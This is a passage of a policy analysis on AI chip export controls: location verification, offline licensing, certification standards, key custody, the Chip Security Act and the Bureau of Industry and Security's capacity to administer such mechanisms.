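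Foster's recollection and the association's objection are compatible if they refer to different standards. The bill would accept inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip, and attestations are clearly feasible. A system that works everywhere and resists cheating is harder to build. CSIS notes that some data centres have no outside internet connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal doesn't prove that someone has moved a chip. Supporters of the bill at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that periodic audits could cover offline data centres. This answers the connectivity objection but brings back some of the inspection work that a chip-level check was supposed to avoid.

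On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This makes it hard to argue that location reporting is infeasible in any form, but it doesn't show that the software would catch a determined smuggler. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia would not elaborate when Reuters asked it earlier whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

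Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that called the announcement a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The shift is smaller on kill switches. In his 2025 post, Reber had contrasted hardwired controls with optional software that customers run knowingly. Fleet Intelligence is still software, and Nvidia has not announced any power to shut down a customer's chips through it. But it is no longer optional for the companies covered by the new requirement, which must accept monitoring to do business with Nvidia. Supporters of chip-level controls had proposed this kind of arrangement.

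### Early reactions from the market

There is little evidence of how customers see this bargain. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts. The Illinois company sells Nvidia systems and has a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new US rules "another hurdle" and worried about "vilifying an entire region". His complaint was mainly about export licensing. BIS had just begun requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, so customers who had already passed background checks now faced another review.

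Rudometkin was much more positive about Fleet Intelligence. If promising to use it would help his customers get approval, he told Martin, "by all means, we're going to do it". This partly supports the idea that buyers will accept a mechanism in exchange for access. But Rudometkin works for an American reseller that profits when sales go through, and he spoke on the day of the announcement. A foreign government or a cloud company with its own privacy obligations might see it differently.

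The 100,000 chips already covered are only slightly better evidence. Fleet Intelligence is free, and it also helps customers monitor their machines' condition and check for tampering. Many customers may have installed it for those reasons, without considering whether they would want to show its records to BIS. The new requirement will be more informative if some neoclouds respond by buying from other suppliers.

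None of these customers has had to accept the risk of a shutdown. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. Under the bill, a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. That would be closer to offline licensing, and buyers who tolerate location reporting might still refuse it.

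## What the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to do

BIS would take on work that ordinary export licensing doesn't involve, whether it exempted chips that have a mechanism or required chips to have one. It would need a technical standard, a way to certify products, an issuer for offline licences, and procedures for refusals, appeals and failures. RAND's abstract assigns none of these duties to BIS, and Castro's summary of the paper mentions only the issuing of licences. Two later proposals describe BIS's role in more detail.

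### Two proposals for certified chips

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) proposes that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt exported chips with those features from new restrictions, while keeping existing controls. For instance, BIS could presume approval for sales to Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates if the chips had secure location verification, and presume denial if they didn't. It could later add offline licensing and bandwidth limits.

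Tao Burga, who co-wrote that paper, gave figures for a similar idea in rebuilding.tech's 2025 proposal for a "High Security" certification. The proposal built on the diffusion rule, since withdrawn. That rule left 18 countries unrestricted, limited chip imports by most others (the middle tier), and kept the strictest controls on China and other adversaries. Under an exception, a company in a middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga would have cut that limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, including India, Malaysia and Singapore. Companies there could still import up to 1,700 if the chips were certified.

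The lower cap would make smuggling easier to notice but not much more expensive. 10,000 chips would cost $250 million at the $25,000 per chip that these figures imply. A smuggler would need six shell companies to import them in a year under the higher cap and 50 under the lower one. Burga estimates that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars, so 50 might cost $250,000, a thousandth of what the chips cost.

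CNAS's version is easier to use now because it relies on licences rather than import caps. BIS could apply it in Malaysia and the four other countries for which it recently introduced licensing. In both designs, BIS would tighten the rules for uncertified chips and leave existing access unchanged for certified ones, so a failed mechanism would do less harm than it would under an exemption. Burga rules out using certification to sell to China or Russia, because a determined government might defeat the mechanism.

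### The standard and the tests

A technical standard has to specify what kind of attacker a mechanism must withstand, and the RAND paper's analysis of attacks can inform that choice. According to CNAS, manufacturers don't typically design commercial mechanisms to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The protections in Nvidia's H100 fail against such an attacker. A standard that existing chips could meet might be enough for a supplementary location check, but not for an exemption covering buyers in China.

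BIS could write exact specifications or set security goals and let companies choose how to meet them. With exact specifications, a company would know in advance whether its product qualifies. rebuilding.tech prefers goals for most mechanisms, since BIS would struggle to specify technology that doesn't exist yet, but accepts exact rules for better-understood ones such as location checks. One suggested goal is that the total cost of defeating a mechanism should rise with the number of chips. If an attacker spent $1 million finding a flaw and could then unlock every chip with software, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $100 per chip. If each chip instead needed $5,000 of laboratory work, unlocking all 10,000 would cost $50 million.

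BIS would have existing work to draw on. CNAS suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of the Commerce Department, build on standards such as FIPS 140-3, which defines four levels of security for secure processors. Burga also cites a 2016 BIS rule that exempts sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypts it well enough. Major cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard, which suggests that companies will build to a BIS specification in return for lighter rules. But BIS would need much tougher tests for chips, because the owner of a smuggled chip wants the mechanism to fail, unlike the owner of encrypted data, who wants the encryption to work.

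Burga would make chip companies prove that their products qualify, for example by hiring independent evaluators and paying outsiders to find flaws. BIS would judge the evidence with help from NIST and the Defense Department. It would certify each chip model once, unlike the Notified Advanced Computing exception, whose shipment-by-shipment process Burga calls cumbersome. This would save BIS a lot of work, but companies would choose and pay the evaluators whose approval they needed. BIS could reduce that conflict of interest by picking the evaluators itself and billing the companies.

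### Who holds the licensing keys

Under offline licensing, someone has to hold the secret key that signs new licences. In Castro's account, the RAND paper leaves open whether the chipmaker or a third party, such as the US government, would hold it.

A chipmaker knows its hardware and already distributes software to its customers, but it earns money from the customers it might have to cut off. BIS has no such interest, and it knows the terms on which it approved each export. In its January 2024 report, CNAS proposed linking a chip's operating licence to those terms. But giving BIS the key would make foreign buyers more afraid that Washington could order their chips shut down. They might worry less if an independent company held the key, although BIS would have to supervise that company.

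CNAS's December 2024 paper suggests that issuing a licence could require the agreement of several parties, including governments and companies. Its authors don't advocate a power to shut chips down at will. How well shared control prevents one depends on how many parties must agree. Suppose BIS, the chipmaker and the buyer's government each hold a key:

| Keys needed for a licence | Keys a thief must steal | Who can block a renewal |
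|---|---|---|
| BIS's key alone | One | BIS |
| Any two of the three | Two | Any two holders together |
| All three | Three | Any one holder |

If any two of the three keys are enough, BIS can't cut off an honest buyer by itself, but the other two holders can keep supplying a smuggler over its objections. Requiring all three lets BIS cut off any buyer, whether a smuggler or an honest one. Splitting the key protects well against theft, but it can't both give BIS a dependable veto and assure buyers that BIS will never misuse it.

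### Limits, refusals and appeals

BIS would probably want to set how much computation each licence allows, whoever issues it, and would have to revise that limit over time. CNAS points out that developers need less and less hardware to reach a given capability, because both chips and algorithms improve. If the computation needed halved every year, a regulator that allowed 10²⁶ operations today would have to lower the limit to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years to maintain the same protection. With offline licensing, the issuer could simply allow less computation in the next licence.

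A fixed set is harder to adjust. CNAS favours bandwidth limits that the exporter can update, but buyers could then no longer be sure that nobody can change the set after the sale. BIS could instead apply new limits only to new products, which would protect existing buyers but leave outdated limits on older sets.

An issuer would need evidence that a chip had been diverted before refusing to renew its licence. CNAS (2025) suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled chips. The issuer could use those records to see who was supposed to have each chip. A location check could then show whether the chip was still where it should be, but a failed check would be weak evidence of diversion by itself.

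Suppose that smugglers have diverted 1 percent of a million exported chips, and that a monthly check fails for 90 percent of the diverted chips and 2 percent of the others. The check would flag 9,000 diverted chips and 19,800 legitimate ones. If the issuer automatically refused every flagged chip, it would cut off about two legitimate chips for each diverted one. It would do better to investigate failures before refusing.

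Buyers would need a quick way to challenge a refusal, because an appeal that takes months is almost useless to a customer whose data centre is about to stop. But if the issuer kept granting full licences during the appeal, smugglers would appeal every refusal. A small temporary licence, perhaps a tenth of the normal allowance, would limit the harm in both cases. Burga's draft rule lets BIS revoke a product's certification at its discretion and provides no appeal, though revocation affects a chipmaker's future sales rather than machines already running.

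BIS would also have to respond if someone defeated a mechanism. Burga's draft would make exporters report such incidents immediately, so that BIS could revoke the certification. Chips already abroad would be harder to deal with. CNAS notes that under offline licensing, the issuer can make owners install security updates by refusing a new licence until they do. This works only if the attacker hasn't disabled the licence check. A fixed set that nobody can alter has no comparable remedy, so BIS would need more confidence in it before granting an exemption.

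### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon give BIS some of these duties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

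Under the committee's version, a chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Commerce would choose among options that include location signals and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but only as far as practicable and with techniques feasible at the time.

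Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes these provisions and compares their deadlines with those in the original bill of May 2025:

| Commerce's duty | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Make exporters report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
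| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. CNAS describes a case that supports this objection, in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Rehman also criticises the bill for allowing, but not requiring, Commerce to record each exported chip's location and user. An issuer of offline licences would need such records.

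The bill would add to export controls, since it requires mechanisms without removing any chip from its classification. It also might not give Commerce the authority to require either of the RAND paper's mechanisms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause from an earlier version under which nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a ban on kill switches, but the clause only means that the bill doesn't require them. Offline licensing can stop a chip and a fixed set slows its outside connections, so if the clause stays in the bill, Commerce would probably need other authority to require them.

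In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence authorisation bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). House and Senate leaders agreed, and Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. As of the next day, congressional leaders had yet to release the package (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In remarks that his office released on 6 December, Senator Jim Banks described export-control legislation as "baked into" the defence bill but still urged the Senate to pass it (IANS 2026, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*). The Chip Security Act is therefore very likely to become law, though perhaps not in exactly the committee's version.

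Banks's own measure in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Unless the final text makes an exception for chips with approved mechanisms, BIS couldn't exempt those chips during that time. The Act also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. BIS has so far addressed remote use in the H200 rule by making licensees disclose remote users. The added work for BIS will depend on whether it has to approve rentals itself or can make data-centre owners check their customers.

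### Georgetown's study of location verification

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses the methods Commerce might choose by whether their results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The two best methods were physical inspections and signals (or "pings") timed between a chip and known servers. Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend a central ping system, with inspectors following up suspicious results. Commerce could satisfy the Chip Security Act with company attestations alone, but CSET's findings are a reason not to do so.

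They judge that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". An earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's recommended system would cost more to run because it also needs inspectors. In a separate cost-benefit analysis, CSET found pings more cost-effective than inspections and recommended only a small number of inspections.

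The CSET researchers expect location checks to generate enforcement leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warn that the checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Their endorsement is more cautious than that of the bill's supporters, and it supports using the checks as a supplementary control much more than as grounds for an exemption.

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues advise BIS to let companies test different methods first, and then either require the best ones or keep the choice open. They also recommend making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and for reporting chips found elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET prefers that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The same reasoning would favour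 an independent issuer for offline licences, although an issuer, unlike a server operator, can stop a customer's chips.

### BIS's capacity

BIS may not have the staff for much of this. rebuilding.tech calls it "chronically underfunded and understaffed" and says it is unlikely to be able to evaluate mechanisms fully in-house. According to CSET, Bloomberg has since examined how staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could slow American chip exports. These descriptions don't include headcounts, so they don't show how many certifications or appeals BIS could handle.

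The hypothetical location check described earlier flagged 28,800 chips a month. If those chips sat in servers of eight that always failed the check together, investigators would have 3,600 cases a month. An officer who closed five cases a day, 20 days a month, could handle 100, so BIS would need 36 officers for this task alone. Halving the rate of false alarms would reduce that to about 24, so a reliable check would be worth paying for.

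Outside auditors could take on some of the cases. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that BIS accredit them, but BIS would first have to build an accreditation system, since none exists yet. Offline licensing would require the most work from BIS over time. Computers could issue the renewals, but people would still have to investigate suspected diversions and decide appeals for as long as the chips were in use. With a fixed set, BIS would do most of the work before the first sale, when it could draw on NIST and the Defense Department for expertise it lacks.
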